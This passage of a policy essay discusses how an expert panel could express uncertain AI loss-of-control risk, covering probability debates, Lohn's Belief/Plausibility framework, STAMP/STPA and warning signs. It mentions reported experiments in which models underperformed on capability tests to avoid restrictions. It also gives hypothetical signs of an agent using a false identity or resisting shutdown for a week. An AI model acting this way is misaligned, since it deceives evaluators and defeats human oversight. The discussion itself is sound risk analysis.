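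- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for human extinction caused by AI. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only for current technology.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and society will develop.
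- **Judgement.** Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing, and their guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

An expert could have an excellent record on other questions and still greatly overestimate the probability of rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two perfectly informed forecasters, one of whom never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. A common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse.

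Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is the most persuasive. Governments have to justify their decisions to the people they burden. A company told not to release its model openly can reasonably ask where the 10% came from, and "experts guessed" is a poor answer. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in private or academic work, and they support forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

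Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that assigning probabilities to rare or unprecedented events is useful in general and can help with policy. One reason to agree is that a government cannot avoid judging how likely a risk is. One that spends nothing on a risk is acting as though the probability were low, and an explicit number would at least let others challenge that assumption. Even Narayanan and Kapoor find numbers useful for explaining their views. When the head of a US regulator called a 15% chance of doom optimistic, they replied that an optimistic estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

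Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. A reader who commented on their essay objected that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone who thinks extinction is possible may well reject it.

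Another commenter pointed out that the risk depends on what people do about it, a problem that better forecasting would not fix. Climate scientists can compare a future with policies to cut emissions to one without them. For AI there is no clear "without" case, because companies try to make their systems controllable simply to make them useful. Two experts could give different probabilities because they assume different amounts of safety work.

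The IPCC's rules do not allow a likelihood term on this evidence, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point. But an IPCC author would still report the evidence and the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply average researchers' guesses. That goes too far for a report that already describes expert opinion, because a survey is better evidence of what experts think than the phrase "some experts".

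### Asking for more than one number

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that officials keep asking how probable a catastrophe is, but also ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. This resembles the IPCC's separation of likelihood from confidence.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. You know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star supports a probability of only 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance. You might estimate the probability at 1/3 based on the sides you have seen, which falls within that gap.

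Two experts could both say 25%, one with strong evidence on both sides and the other with almost no evidence on either. For the second expert, Belief could be as low as 0.1% and Plausibility as high as 99.7%. An official should probably fund research if the experts know very little, and precautions if they know a lot and still say 25%.

The method has problems when experts disagree. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both leave the remaining probability unassigned, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, Belief falls to about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that the formulas can give strange results, and that experts are still trying "to quantify the unknowable".

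Readers could also misunderstand the vocabulary. In Lohn's sense, a catastrophe is highly plausible whenever there is little evidence against it, but a newspaper reader would take "99.7% plausible" to mean nearly certain. A panel would find the three questions more useful than the technical terms.

### Statements that need no overall probability

A panel can tell governments a good deal without estimating the overall chance of loss of control. For example, it could make a **conditional statement** such as "If AI progress stalls before 2030, AI systems will probably lack the capabilities for loss of control." Governments can then watch whether progress is stalling, although a finance ministry setting this year's budget still has to guess how likely a stall is.

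If the panel names the points of dispute, such as whether people could shut down a misbehaving system, officials know which research to fund, but they still don't know how worried to be.

**Storylines** help the people who run particular systems. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) cite researchers who think conventional probability methods do not work for complex systems that include AI. Barrett and colleagues borrow a safety engineering method for finding ways that control could fail. An analyst examines whatever makes the decisions, the sensors that inform it, the means by which it acts and the process it is supposed to control. This can reveal dangers even when every part works as designed. One example in the paper is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The paper leaves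 open whether the method would work for AI systems as capable as people.

Warning signs fit the IPCC's approach best, because IPCC authors are supposed to explain the "key indicators" when they cannot give a confidence level. A panel could name a few signs in advance, such as an AI agent that rents computing power under a false identity or keeps running for a week while its operator tries to stop it. Later panels could then report which had happened, and readers would notice if a panel dropped one without saying so.

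Tests alone would be a poor source of such signs. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A panel should therefore also count incidents outside the laboratory, though it would depend on companies to report them. Some signs, such as an agent resisting its operator for a week, may also give warning rather late.

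A panel could combine several of these approaches in one short passage:

> General-purpose AI systems may cause active loss of control by 2040 (limited evidence, low agreement). The relevant capabilities will keep improving until 2030 (medium confidence). Experts disagree in particular about whether people could shut down a misbehaving system. An AI agent that kept running for a week despite its operator's efforts to stop it would be strong evidence that the risk had grown.

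Both worried and sceptical experts could probably agree to this wording, and an official would learn more from it than from "uncertain likelihood". A finance ministry still could not work out from it how much to spend.
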